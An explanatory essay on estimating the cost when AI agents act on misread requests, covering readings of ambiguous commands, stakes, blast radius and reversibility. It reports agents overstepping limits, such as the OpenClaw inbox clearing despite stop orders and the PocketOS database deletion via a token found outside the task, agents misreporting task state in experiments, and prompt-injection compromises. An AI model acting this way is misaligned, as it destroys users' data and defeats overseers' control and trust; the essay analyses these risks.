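# Estimating the cost of an AI agent acting on a misread request

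## What a misread request is and what counts as its cost

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a system that learns from a great deal of text how to produce more of it) operates other software on a person's behalf. A chatbot can explain how to tidy a mailbox, but an agent with access to the mailbox can sort, send and delete the email itself. It does this through tool calls. A tool is a function that another program offers, and a tool call is a short structured command in which the model names the function and fills in the details. *CONTRAMEM* (2026), a paper on how agents can build up a memory of procedures, describes a tool that removes an email, given the email's identifier and the name of its folder.

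Many tool calls change nothing. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 541 tools in its 42 simulated test environments into 246 that look something up, 119 that check a condition and 176 that "commit", meaning that they change the state of the environment. Most of the cost of a misunderstanding comes from commit calls. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) contrasts a chatbot's wrong answer, which a person can read, recognize as wrong and discard, with a deleted record, which stays deleted however the conversation continues. The contrast is slightly overstated, since people do act on wrong answers, but they at least have a chance to look first.

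People give agents requests in ordinary language, which leaves things open. Liu and colleagues give the example "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. Each possible meaning is a reading of the request. A misreading is acting on a reading the user did not intend, even if the agent carries out the action flawlessly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian take a cruder case from a Microsoft AI Red Team list of failures, in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the whole database table.

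A request can also have more than one reading because a detail is missing. "Give Sarah a bonus", another of Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's examples, leaves out which Sarah is meant and how much to give her. Liu and colleagues treat missing details and ambiguous actions as separate problems, which makes sense for testing whether an agent spots them. The difference matters less for estimating cost, because each possible Sarah gives a different reading of the request, and paying the wrong one is a misreading.

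*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps a short list of possible intents, which a language model proposes. The assistant weights each intent by how well it fits the conversation so far and updates the weights when the user answers a question. With any such list, an assistant cannot estimate the cost of a misreading if the list leaves out what the user meant.

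### Failures that are not misreadings

An agent can read a request correctly and carry it out badly. For example, it may know that the user wants one newsletter deleted but pass the identifier of a different message. This is presumably why the tool description in *CONTRAMEM* requires exact identifiers from an earlier listing. The description also warns against calling the tool when the user meant to move or keep the email. That mistake would be a misreading, and using the correct identifier would not prevent it.

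A false belief about the environment is another, separate problem. The agent understands what the user wants but is wrong about the facts, for example because the web page it relies on is out of date or an earlier step failed without an error message. Checking the page again might correct an error caused by outdated information, but asking the user what they meant would not.

The third case is manipulation by someone else. A stranger can put instructions in an email in the hope that an agent reading it will follow them, which is usually called prompt injection. In *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that an agent fell for this sort of deception. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) includes a rubric for reviewing agents' work, under which an action is authorised only if the user's own words or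 the agent's standing rules allow it. Text that the agent comes across in the user's apps cannot authorise an action. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is following someone other than the user, which is different from misunderstanding the user's request.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Agents in their tests cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, and left the user with no flight. One could call this bad execution, because the agents took the steps in the wrong order, or equally a misreading, because the user surely meant "cancel if you can rebook" and the agents acted on "cancel, then try to rebook".

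Real incidents tend to be messier. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she approved. It began clearing the inbox anyway, and according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she ordered it twice to stop before she ran to the computer and killed the program. In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she explained that the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she said, was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the agent compresses earlier material to fit the model's limited working memory, and her instruction to wait was lost.

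Yue's request was clear, but if her explanation is right, the agent was by then working from a version with a clause missing. From the outside, that is hard to distinguish from a plain misreading. A leftover "be proactive" instruction in the agent's settings may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed all the ones she could find but didn't know whether she had missed one.

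Distinguishing a misread request from other failures matters mainly for judging how likely a failure is and what would prevent it. Permanently losing an important email does the same harm whether the agent misread the request, picked the wrong identifier or obeyed a stranger. Much of what follows about cost therefore applies to the other failures too, but estimating their probabilities requires different evidence.

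### What the cost is measured against

The error cost of a misreading is how much worse off people are than if the agent had acted on the intended reading. Comparing the result with the situation before the agent acted can make a correct action look harmful and a misreading look helpful. Suppose a user wants 500 old messages deleted. If the agent deletes them, the loss of 500 messages looks like damage, although the user got what they asked for. If the agent archives them instead, the tidier inbox looks like a gain, although the user still has to go back and delete the messages.

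Formal work on clarifying questions uses the same baseline. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) bases its model on expected regret, which is how much an agent stands to lose by acting now rather than with full information. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model, the value of the final result depends on the user's hidden intent, so the same mailbox can score well for one user and badly for another. The model then subtracts the interaction's burden on the user, such as the effort of answering questions or dealing with a wrong action.

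That last item is easy to forget. Work that someone must redo belongs in the error cost, and so does the work of clearing up first. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) does this bookkeeping for a robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The unit is one retry. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 10, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start over, and after that it still needs the correct repair, for a total of 11. The correct repair would have been necessary in any case, so the error cost is the difference, 10. (The robot's mistake is a wrong diagnosis and not a misreading, but the sums work the same way.)

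Error cost also covers people other than the user. If the agent pays the wrong Sarah, she may have to return money she has already spent, and the right Sarah waits for hers. The rubric in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* covers only what the difference from the request cost the user, which a reviewer judges from what changed in the user's accounts. An hour the user later spends on repairs would not show up there.

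### Clean up my Gmail

Google's help pages use "clean up" in two senses. An older page, *Archive or mute Gmail messages*, presents archiving and muting as ways to clean up an inbox without deleting anything. In the instructions for its storage manager, Google uses "clean up" for a procedure that ends with a button marked "Permanently delete", and the "Clean up space" option in the Gmail app leads to the same storage manager. A user could correctly use the phrase in either sense.

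The three readings do quite different things to a mailbox:

- An archived message leaves the inbox but stays under the "All Mail" label, and the user can move it back at any time, according to Google's *Archive Gmail messages*.
- A deleted message goes to the trash for 30 days. After that, Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages* warns, nobody can recover it.
- Unsubscribing through Gmail's subscription page removes the user from all of a sender's active mailing lists and can take a few days to work, as Google's *Manage your subscriptions in Gmail* explains. It is about future mail, so the old messages stay where they are.

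The table compares the reading the user intended with the one the agent acted on. Each cell gives the error cost, so cells where the two match are zero.

| Intended reading | Agent archives | Agent deletes (to trash) | Agent unsubscribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | None | Within 30 days: finding the messages and moving them back. Later: the messages are lost | Archiving still to do; wanted newsletters stop until the user signs up again |
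| Delete | Deleting still to do; until then the messages turn up in searches and take up storage | None | Deleting still to do; wanted newsletters stop until the user signs up again |
| Unsubscribe | Newsletters keep coming; unsubscribing still to do; perhaps messages to move back | Newsletters keep coming; unsubscribing still to do; old issues lost after 30 days | None |

In the two cells where the agent swaps archiving and deleting, deleting messages the user wanted archived generally has a higher cost than the reverse. The user can easily restore deleted messages for a month, but can't recover them after that. If the agent archived messages the user wanted deleted, the user can still delete them at any time.

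Archiving by mistake does have a drawback. *Deletion Considered Harmful* (2025), a study of how people manage their files and messages, points out that redundant items make the right one harder to find, and Gmail's search results include archived mail. But the study also notes that deletion has even greater drawbacks when it may be irreversible, and suggests that this could make people reluctant to delete much at all.

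In at least one situation, archiving mail the user wanted deleted is worse than deleting mail the user wanted archived. When an account runs out of storage, Google returns incoming messages to their senders. A user in that position who says "clean up my Gmail" almost certainly wants space, and archiving frees none. Mail bounces every day the agent's mistake goes unnoticed. Which mistake is worse therefore depends on the user's circumstances as well as on the two commands.

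The harm from a misread request also depends on the tool. Pressing "Delete" in Gmail moves a message to the trash, but programs can also use the "users.messages.delete" call, which Google's *Method* reference page describes as immediate, permanent and impossible to undo. The page recommends the trash call instead. An agent that misreads "clean up" as "delete" therefore does much more harm with the delete call than with the button. News reports can blur this difference. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had wiped Yue's inbox, but in a message quoted by Hindustan Times, the agent told her it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Under Gmail's rules, she would have a month to recover the trashed ones.

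### Likely readings and cheap readings

Some errors do more harm than others, so acting on the most likely reading is not always best. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring unsubscribing, that there is a 70% chance the user means "delete" and a 30% chance they mean "archive". Wrongly archiving gives the user 5 minutes of extra work, and wrongly deleting does harm equivalent to an hour of work. The expected error cost of an action is the sum of the costs of its possible errors, each weighted by its probability. This is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes for deleting and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 minutes for archiving, so archiving is better on average even though the user probably means "delete".

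The result depends on the assumption that a wrong deletion wastes an hour of the user's time. With the same probabilities, deleting has the lower expected error cost if a wrong deletion wastes less than about 12 minutes, which is plausible for a user who spots the mistake the same afternoon and restores the messages from the trash. If the account is full, so that a wrong archiving also wastes an hour, archiving has an expected error cost of 42 minutes and the agent should delete.

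These sums separate the probability of a misreading from its cost once it has happened, as does the robot example. The robot's error cost is 10 whether its diagnosis is right 40% or 80% of the time, but the expected error cost falls from 6 to 2. The robot needs one correct repair in either case, which adds 1, so acting at once costs 7 at 40% accuracy and 3 at 80%. Asking a person first, with an interruption cost of 3, costs 5.4 and 4.8 once the paper allows for unhelpful answers. The robot should therefore ask first if it is right 40% of the time and act at once if it is right 80% of the time.

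A better language model lowers the probability of misreading a request but not the cost of acting on the mistake, whereas a trash folder lowers only the cost, by letting the user recover deleted files. An agent that tracks only its own confidence will treat a 70% guess about a draft like a 70% guess about a bank transfer. People do not seem to reason that way. In two experiments, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people tend to ask for clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss. Language models are less dependable, since all 17 that Liu and colleagues tested sometimes went ahead when they should have held back. An agent does not always need to ask, even when an error is likely. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that asking first often brings no benefit when the user can easily correct the agent afterwards.

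Four components determine the cost of a misreading once it has happened, and a single formula can combine them:

- The stakes are what can be lost for each person, item or sum affected if nobody puts anything right, such as the value of one deleted email.
- The blast radius is how many people, records or systems one wrong action affects, whether that is one email or the whole inbox.
- Reversibility is whether someone can return everything to its earlier state, can only make up for the damage in some other way, or can do neither.
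- The time to notice is how long it takes until someone who can respond recognises the action as wrong, which matters most when, as with Gmail's 30 days, undoing works only for a limited period.

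## Stakes and blast radius: how much is lost and how widely

If everyone affected by an action loses the same amount, the total loss is the loss per person (the stakes) multiplied by the number of people affected (the blast radius).

Engineers who run large computer systems try to limit both the severity of a failure and the number of people it affects. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a book chapter about finding weaknesses in a system by deliberately breaking parts of it, sets the goal of causing "only a few customers a small amount of pain". A test that meets only half of this goal could still hurt a few customers badly or annoy all of them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, likewise treats high stakes and wide-ranging use as separate attributes that make a tool riskier.

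### Counting what one action affects

Suppose an agent enters a double dose in one patient's medication reminder. A double dose of a vitamin rarely matters, but a double dose of a blood thinner can cause serious, even fatal, bleeding. The blast radius is one patient in both cases, so counting the people affected is easy but almost no help in estimating the stakes.

The loss from a typo in a newsletter to 50,000 people depends heavily on how many readers it affects, as well as on how much each one loses. If every reader stumbles over it for one second, the total is about 14 hours, but nobody loses anything significant. If the typo is in the date of an event, and one reader in a hundred turns up on the wrong day and wastes two hours, 500 people lose a total of 1,000 hours. Averaging over all recipients gives the same total (0.02 hours each), but multiplying two hours by 50,000 would overstate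 the loss a hundredfold.

When an agent deletes one file, the blast radius is one file, and the stakes depend on whether another copy exists. If a colleague has the same version, the user only has to ask for it. Otherwise, someone has to recreate the file, which is impossible for some files, such as a recording of a relative who has since died.

A customer table is harder to count because it is one object in a database but may describe thousands of people. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a company's live database. By the agent's own count, the database covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. One could treat such a table as a single item, with stakes equal to what the business loses without it, or as 1,206 records, each with a much smaller loss. Either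 works if the stakes and the blast radius use the same unit, but counting by record tends to miss losses that come from losing the whole table, such as a day when the company can't trade.

Losses with the same total can also differ in how they are spread. Most people would rather impose a fourteen-hour loss spread over 50,000 readers than take fourteen hours from one person. An estimate that records only the total leaves out this difference.

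### Kinds of loss

Hours are a convenient unit, but a misreading can cost people other things:

- Money, when an agent pays the wrong sum or orders the wrong goods. *How are AI agents used?* gives tools for transferring cryptocurrency as an example, because the financial damage can be immediate and irreversible.
- Hours of work, which someone spends on finding out what happened, clearing up and doing the task again.
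- Missed deadlines. This loss doesn't grow steadily with the delay. A grant application that goes in an hour late may be worth nothing, while one that goes in a week later than planned but before the closing date loses nothing.
- Privacy. Someone learns what they should not have known, and the person concerned may be worse off even if it never costs them money or work.
- Trust, which may show up later as money when customers leave. An estimate that counts both the damaged reputation and the full revenue from those customers partly counts the same loss twice.
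- Harm to people who never made the request. They can lose any of the things above, so this is really a matter of who bears the loss, but it is easy to overlook because the agent talks only to the user.

*ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a Russian-language news story in The Insider, mentions two examples of harm to outsiders. Both come from a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude sent police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete, false visa applications through the US State Department's website. The story doesn't attribute either to a misread request. Still, a false tip takes up detectives' time and may bring suspicion on someone who has never used an AI agent.

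### What the command does not show

An agent about to delete a file can usually look up the file's name, size and date. These don't show that the user needs it on Monday, or that the only other copy was on a laptop someone has thrown away.

In April 2026, a customer of Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, could not start their database because two storage volumes (roughly, virtual disks) were attached in the same place. They ran a command to delete one of them, and in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post asking for help on Railway's forum, they said they had picked the one with their production data, the live data the business runs on. Deleting the other volume would have taken the same command with a different identifier, and would presumably have fixed the fault. A person seems to have made this mistake, but an agent would have had no more information for choosing between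 the two identifiers unless it first checked what the volumes contained.

When an agent deletes files, the deadline for them can matter as much as their contents. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated the claim that morning, and articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* spread it abroad.

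The broadcaster, TV4, disputes that AI was involved. According to The Insider's chronology, TV4 first said that it knew nothing of an agent, then that no AI agent had acted independently, and by mid-afternoon that its investigation had traced the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* noted that the programme director, Mia Lindqvist, had not entirely ruled out AI. The latest account, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 has an interest in the outcome, and Aftonbladet's sources may too, but nobody has published evidence that an agent was responsible. The case should therefore not count as an agent's error, let alone as a misread request.

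The incident still illustrates stakes well, because the loss was the same whoever deleted the edit. The premiere was due on 22 November, and TV4 has moved it to 2027. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites Aftonbladet's figures of several hundred days of lost work and several hundred people who must now help to replace it. If someone had run the same delete command a month after the broadcast, Mastiff would presumably have lost an archive copy and viewers would not have noticed.

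The figure of several hundred days appears to describe the work that went into the first edit, but the loss is the work needed to make another one, plus the delay. Editors who have already chosen their scenes may be faster the second time, or slower if they have moved on to other jobs. They can remake the edit only because the raw footage survived, as Lindqvist pointed out. An agent deciding whether to delete the edit would have needed to know about the footage, the premiere and the state of the backup, which turned out not to work.

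An agent can find out some of these facts. A calendar may list the premiere, and a search may turn up a second copy. When the agent can't find out, it should treat the stakes as unknown rather than low.

### How far a wrong action reaches

People use "blast radius" to mean three things: what an agent's permissions allow it to affect, what its action actually affects, and what other systems and people do as a result.

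Permissions limit what the agent can do directly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested limits on the files the agent can open, its network connections, how many requests it can make and how much it can spend. Its example is Codex CLI, a coding agent that can run in a "full-auto" mode because a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, limits the damage. Tighter limits also reduce what the agent can accomplish. In practice, permissions are often wider than the task requires. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security research, warns that small departures from an instruction can then trigger actions with a large impact. The usual remedy is to give a program only the access its task needs, a principle the survey traces to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975.

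An action normally affects far less than the agent's permissions allow. If an agent with full access to a mailbox archives one newsletter, it has affected one message. To estimate the damage from a particular misreading, an agent should start from the action it is about to take, because it already knows which command it would send. The most its permissions allow is a more useful measure for someone deciding how much access to grant, before anyone knows what the agent will do with it.

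An action can affect things the agent has no permission to change. Suppose an agent deletes one calendar event, and the calendar program sends a cancellation to 40 guests, some of whom cancel their train tickets. The agent had no access to the tickets, and no limit on its calendar permissions would have prevented this while still letting it delete events.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a much larger case at Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. An agent there was assigned only to sort incoming problem reports, but it shared credentials with the system that publishes new versions of the software. Someone compromised the agent through prompt injection, which led to the publication of an unauthorized package. The cause was manipulation rather than a misreading, but an agent that misread a request could have used the same credentials. Publishing was one action on one package,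 but the number of people affected depended on how many installed it.

The paper also tested whether restricting agents prevents harm. In experiments where several agents competed, blocking actions outside an agent's assigned task prevented most of the harm to the others, at least when the agent could succeed by fair means. But agents could still disadvantage a rival by misreporting the state of their own task, which they were allowed to report on. An office assistant's situation differs from these tests, but a wrong report from an assistant can mislead colleagues in the same way, and permissions would not stop it.

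Downstream effects often take time to develop. *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Tang, 2024) describes two ways to contain a failure: dividing the system into separate cells so that the failure can't spread, and recovering so quickly that it has little time to spread.

None of these quantities captures the same mistake happening in many places. *How are AI agents used?* points out that the actions of agents with similar training are more correlated than those of the people they replace. If a thousand companies use one model and it misreads "remove inactive users" the same way at all of them, each action has a blast radius of only one company. The model's developer has to include the losses at all thousand companies in its estimate, although each company can count only its own.

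### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. Its customers, mostly car rental firms, use the software for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

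The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers test changes. It found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. This required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and had not realised that it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

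The agent then sent Railway a single API call (a command from a program to a service) to delete the volume. Railway did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold both the production database and Railway's backups of the volume, so the backups were lost too. The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental desks to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories kept by Stripe, a payments company. PocketOS restored the old backup, which got its customers working again, but firms that had signed up in the previous three months had no account in the restored database, and Stripe went on billing them. Crane expected that to take weeks to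 fix. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. The figure may come from Crane's description of his post as a "30-hour timeline", since he doesn't say exactly when service returned.

The blast radius varied widely depending on whether it was measured by what the token could access, what the call deleted, or who was affected downstream. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account. The call deleted one volume, so counting only volumes beforehand would have given a blast radius of one. But the deletion disrupted rental firms across the United States and their customers, even though the agent had no access to any of them.

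On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data". He explained that Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster, and that the agent's call had made the backups look unavailable. Some reports, including The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* and one by Techzine, describe lasting gaps, presumably because they rely on Crane's first post. The recovery came too late to prevent the rental firms' disruption on Saturday.

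Nobody could have counted on this outcome in advance. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier had used the same call. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told them that the call deletes data immediately and permanently. Another customer, docrocket-mad, deleted part of a live database and cited the PocketOS recovery when asking for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that the case was "completely different" and did not have the same safeguards.

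It is unclear whether the agent misread anything. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", but Crane's post mentions no such command. He writes that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task, but the register labels that summary as AI-generated. Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it acted on its own interpretation of the task. The deletion is good evidence of how far the damage from one action can spread, but not of how often agents misunderstand requests.

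The agent's "confession" doesn't establish why it deleted the volume. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. If that were true, the cause would be a false belief about the environment, not a misread request. But a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which need not match what led to the action. Crane could check some of the reply against his own records, such as the rule against destructive commands, but he had no comparable way to check the part about guessing.

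### When losses interact

Multiplying stakes by blast radius assumes that each loss is independent of the others. That assumption fails for a database and its backup. Suppose restoring a lost database from its backup takes two hours, and replacing a lost backup takes ten minutes. Adding the two gives an estimate of 2 hours and 10 minutes for losing both. But if both are lost at once, someone may need 400 hours to reconstruct the records from emails and payment histories.

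A backup could also be counted under reversibility, since its purpose is to undo damage. The estimate comes out the same under either heading, as long as it allows for an action destroying the means of undoing it. Crane describes the backup arrangement at Railway as a copy "in the same blast radius as the original".

The two losses need not happen together either. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". An agent that deletes an old backup on Monday does ten minutes' worth of harm. If it deletes the database on Tuesday, it does nearly 400 hours' worth, although the same deletion would have done only two hours' worth on Sunday, before the backup was gone. An agent that evaluates each command without tracking what it has already deleted would underestimate the harm of the second deletion by a factor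 of about 200.

The loss per person can also grow with the number of people affected. A rental desk that has lost one booking in fifty can ask that customer for the confirmation email. If it has lost every booking, staff have to ask everyone in the queue, without knowing which cars they have promised to whom.

Interaction between items can also make the total loss smaller. Losing four of five identical copies of a photograph does almost no harm, and one correction may be enough for all 50,000 readers of a newsletter. Multiplying the loss per item by the number of items works when the items are independent. Otherwise, the agent has to estimate the loss for the whole set at once, and should check in particular whether the set includes the last copy of anything or something people would need for the repair.

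### Losses without a price

Many people would object that no number can stand for a patient's health, a leaked secret or a customer's trust, so any total that includes them is made up. The objection has some merit, because a figure such as $4,000 for a breach of confidence looks precise, but two careful people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

An agent often doesn't need to put a figure on the loss, because it is choosing between a few actions, one of which is usually to ask the user. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it has misread a request to delete a folder, and that asking would settle the question but take two minutes of the user's time. Deleting at once is better only if a wrong deletion would be less bad for the user than losing 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 minutes. If the folder contains the only copies of a family's photographs, losing them is clearly worse than that,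 even without an estimate of their value.

Ranges work the same way. If a wrong deletion would destroy between three hours and a month of work, the agent should ask, whichever end of the range is closer to the truth. A range from ten minutes to a month doesn't settle whether to ask, since the 40-minute threshold lies inside it. The agent could try to narrow the range, for example by looking for a second copy, but the question is so short that it may as well ask.

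Rankings require even less information. If wrongly archiving a message does no more harm than wrongly deleting it in money, hours, privacy or anything else, and less harm in at least one of these, then archiving is the safer mistake, and there is no need to convert privacy into money. However, rankings can't account for probabilities. Most people would agree that leaking a medical record is worse than missing a meeting. To decide whether to accept a 1% chance of the leak to avoid a 50% chance of missing the meeting, an agent also needs to know whether the leak is more than 50 times as bad. People can often answer that question even if they would refuse to price either loss.

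A stricter objection is that some losses should never be risked for convenience, however small the chance. Taken literally, this would rule out almost everything an agent does, since nearly any message or booking has some tiny chance of contributing to a serious accident. In practice the principle needs a threshold, such as a rule that the agent must ask before it changes a dose. Setting the threshold still takes a rough judgement of how much delay the protection is worth. But people can agree on such a rule without agreeing on what a life is worth in money, and an agent can follow it without estimating that value or weighing the delay.

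## Reversibility: restoring, compensating and losing for good

People can repair the effects of a misread request in two ways. Restoration returns everything affected to its earlier state and keeps any legitimate work done since, as when someone moves an email out of the trash. Compensation makes the result acceptable without returning to the earlier state, for example through a refund or a correction. Apologising to a customer who received the wrong email is compensation, because the customer has still read it. An action is irreversible if neither repair is possible.

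### What a database can take back

This vocabulary comes from database research. If a computer crashes halfway through moving money between two accounts, the money must not leave one account without reaching the other. The database therefore treats the withdrawal and the deposit as one transaction, which happens completely or not at all. To cancel a half-finished transaction, it looks up the old values in a log and writes them back.

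Jim Gray, in *The Transaction Concept* (1981), pointed out that this works only for some actions:

- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing.
- Protected actions, such as changing a database record, are ones the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails.
- Real actions are ones that nothing can undo. Gray's examples are operating cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

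In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, he gave drilling a hole in a piece of metal as another example of a real action. His rule was to delay real actions until the rest of the transaction had succeeded. A cash machine that follows this rule checks the balance and records the withdrawal before it pays out any notes.

The automatic undo works only until the transaction commits, which is when the database makes its changes permanent. After that, the only way to alter the effects is to run another transaction. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone has to make a second payment. Gray called this a compensating transaction and noted that accountants had long done the same, leaving a wrong entry in the books and adding a new one to correct it.

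People usually discover a misreading after the commit. No step fails, so the database commits the wrong change just as it would the right one.

Gray described compensation in 1981, although recent papers on agents tend to trace it to "Sagas" (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. In his example, a customer cancels a trip. The airline and the hotel have each completed a transaction, so the travel agent can't erase the bookings and has to cancel each one. Gray suggested that each step should leave a record of how to compensate for it, and that the last resort could be a message asking a person for help.

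Garcia-Molina and Salem made this into a general method. A saga is a long job split into a series of smaller transactions, each with its own compensating transaction. If the system has booked a flight and a car but can't get a hotel room, it cancels the car and then the flight. Until it does, other people can see the bookings, and someone may miss the last seat on the plane. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, a blog post for engineers, notes that compensation doesn't have to return the database to its original state. A cancelled booking may leave behind a fee and an entry in the customer's history.

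*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) uses "compensation" more broadly, to cover everything from plain undo to special-purpose repairs. The narrower sense, which excludes plain undo, is more useful for estimating cost because compensation, unlike restoration, leaves a difference that somebody has to accept or pay for.

### Two ways of sorting an agent's actions

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. Zhai, Li and Wang, in *Revisable by Design* (2026), use four classes:

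- Idempotent actions leave the outside world as it was, such as reading a file.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a new file, for example, reverses creating it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable result.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one with a prohibitive cost.

Zhai and colleagues' term "idempotent" is slightly misleading. Their description and examples cover only actions that change nothing, but their formal condition is the word's usual meaning, that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Switching on a setting or deleting a file also meets that condition, even though each changes something.

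Waghmare and Sufi, in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), use five classes, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

- R0, no effect: the agent can act on its own.
- R1, restorable: the agent can act and then tell the user.
- R2, compensable: a known further action leads to an accepted equivalent at a limited, predictable cost. The agent should ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved.
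- R3, hard to recover: recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The class also includes changes to access, passwords, the availability of a service or physical objects. The agent should ask every time.
- R4, irreversible: the action discloses information, destroys something for good or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate. The agent should never do this without explicit authorisation.

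The table classifies six actions under both schemes. Five are examples from Zhai and colleagues. The access change's class in their scheme, and all the classes in the last column, follow from the definitions.

| Action | Four classes | R0 to R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Idempotent | R0, no effect |
| Create a private file | Reversible | R1, restorable |
| Book a ticket with a cancellation fee | Compensable | R2, compensable |
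| Remove a colleague's access to a folder | Reversible | R3, hard to recover |
| Email a customer | Compensable | R4, irreversible |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Irreversible | R4, irreversible |

The schemes differ on the email and the access change. Zhai and colleagues count the email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because the recipient may already have read it. Which classification is more accurate depends on what the email contains. A correction repairs nearly all the damage from a wrong meeting time, but almost none from sending another customer's invoice. An agent that knows what it is about to send can tell these cases apart, whereas a label attached to the email tool would be the same for both.

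Giving the colleague access again restores the permission exactly, so the change is reversible under the four-class scheme. Waghmare and Sufi nevertheless assign all access changes to R3, and they acknowledge that this class combines recoveries that need a person with changes to access or availability, however easy those changes are to reverse. Caution is reasonable because a colleague who could not open the folder on the day of a deadline has lost something that restoring the permission does not bring back. But that loss concerns how much harm the action does, which R3 partly measures.

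The schemes also differ in how they treat authority. Zhai and colleagues call an action reversible if an inverse exists. Waghmare and Sufi consider whether the person or agent responsible can already carry out that inverse. If an agent deletes a file that only an administrator can restore, the action is reversible in the first scheme and R3 in the second. The second classification is more useful before the agent acts, because the administrator may be unavailable.

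Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 real tools and put 333 in R0. Of the 203 that can change something, 31 are restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible (R4). These are draft labels, which a reviewer often disagreed with, and each describes the broadest effect a tool can have, so they don't show that 57% of what agents do to the world is permanent. A tool that can make any change to a database is R4 because some of those changes destroy data, although most individual changes may be easy to reverse. Tools that the classifier doesn't recognise also go in R4.

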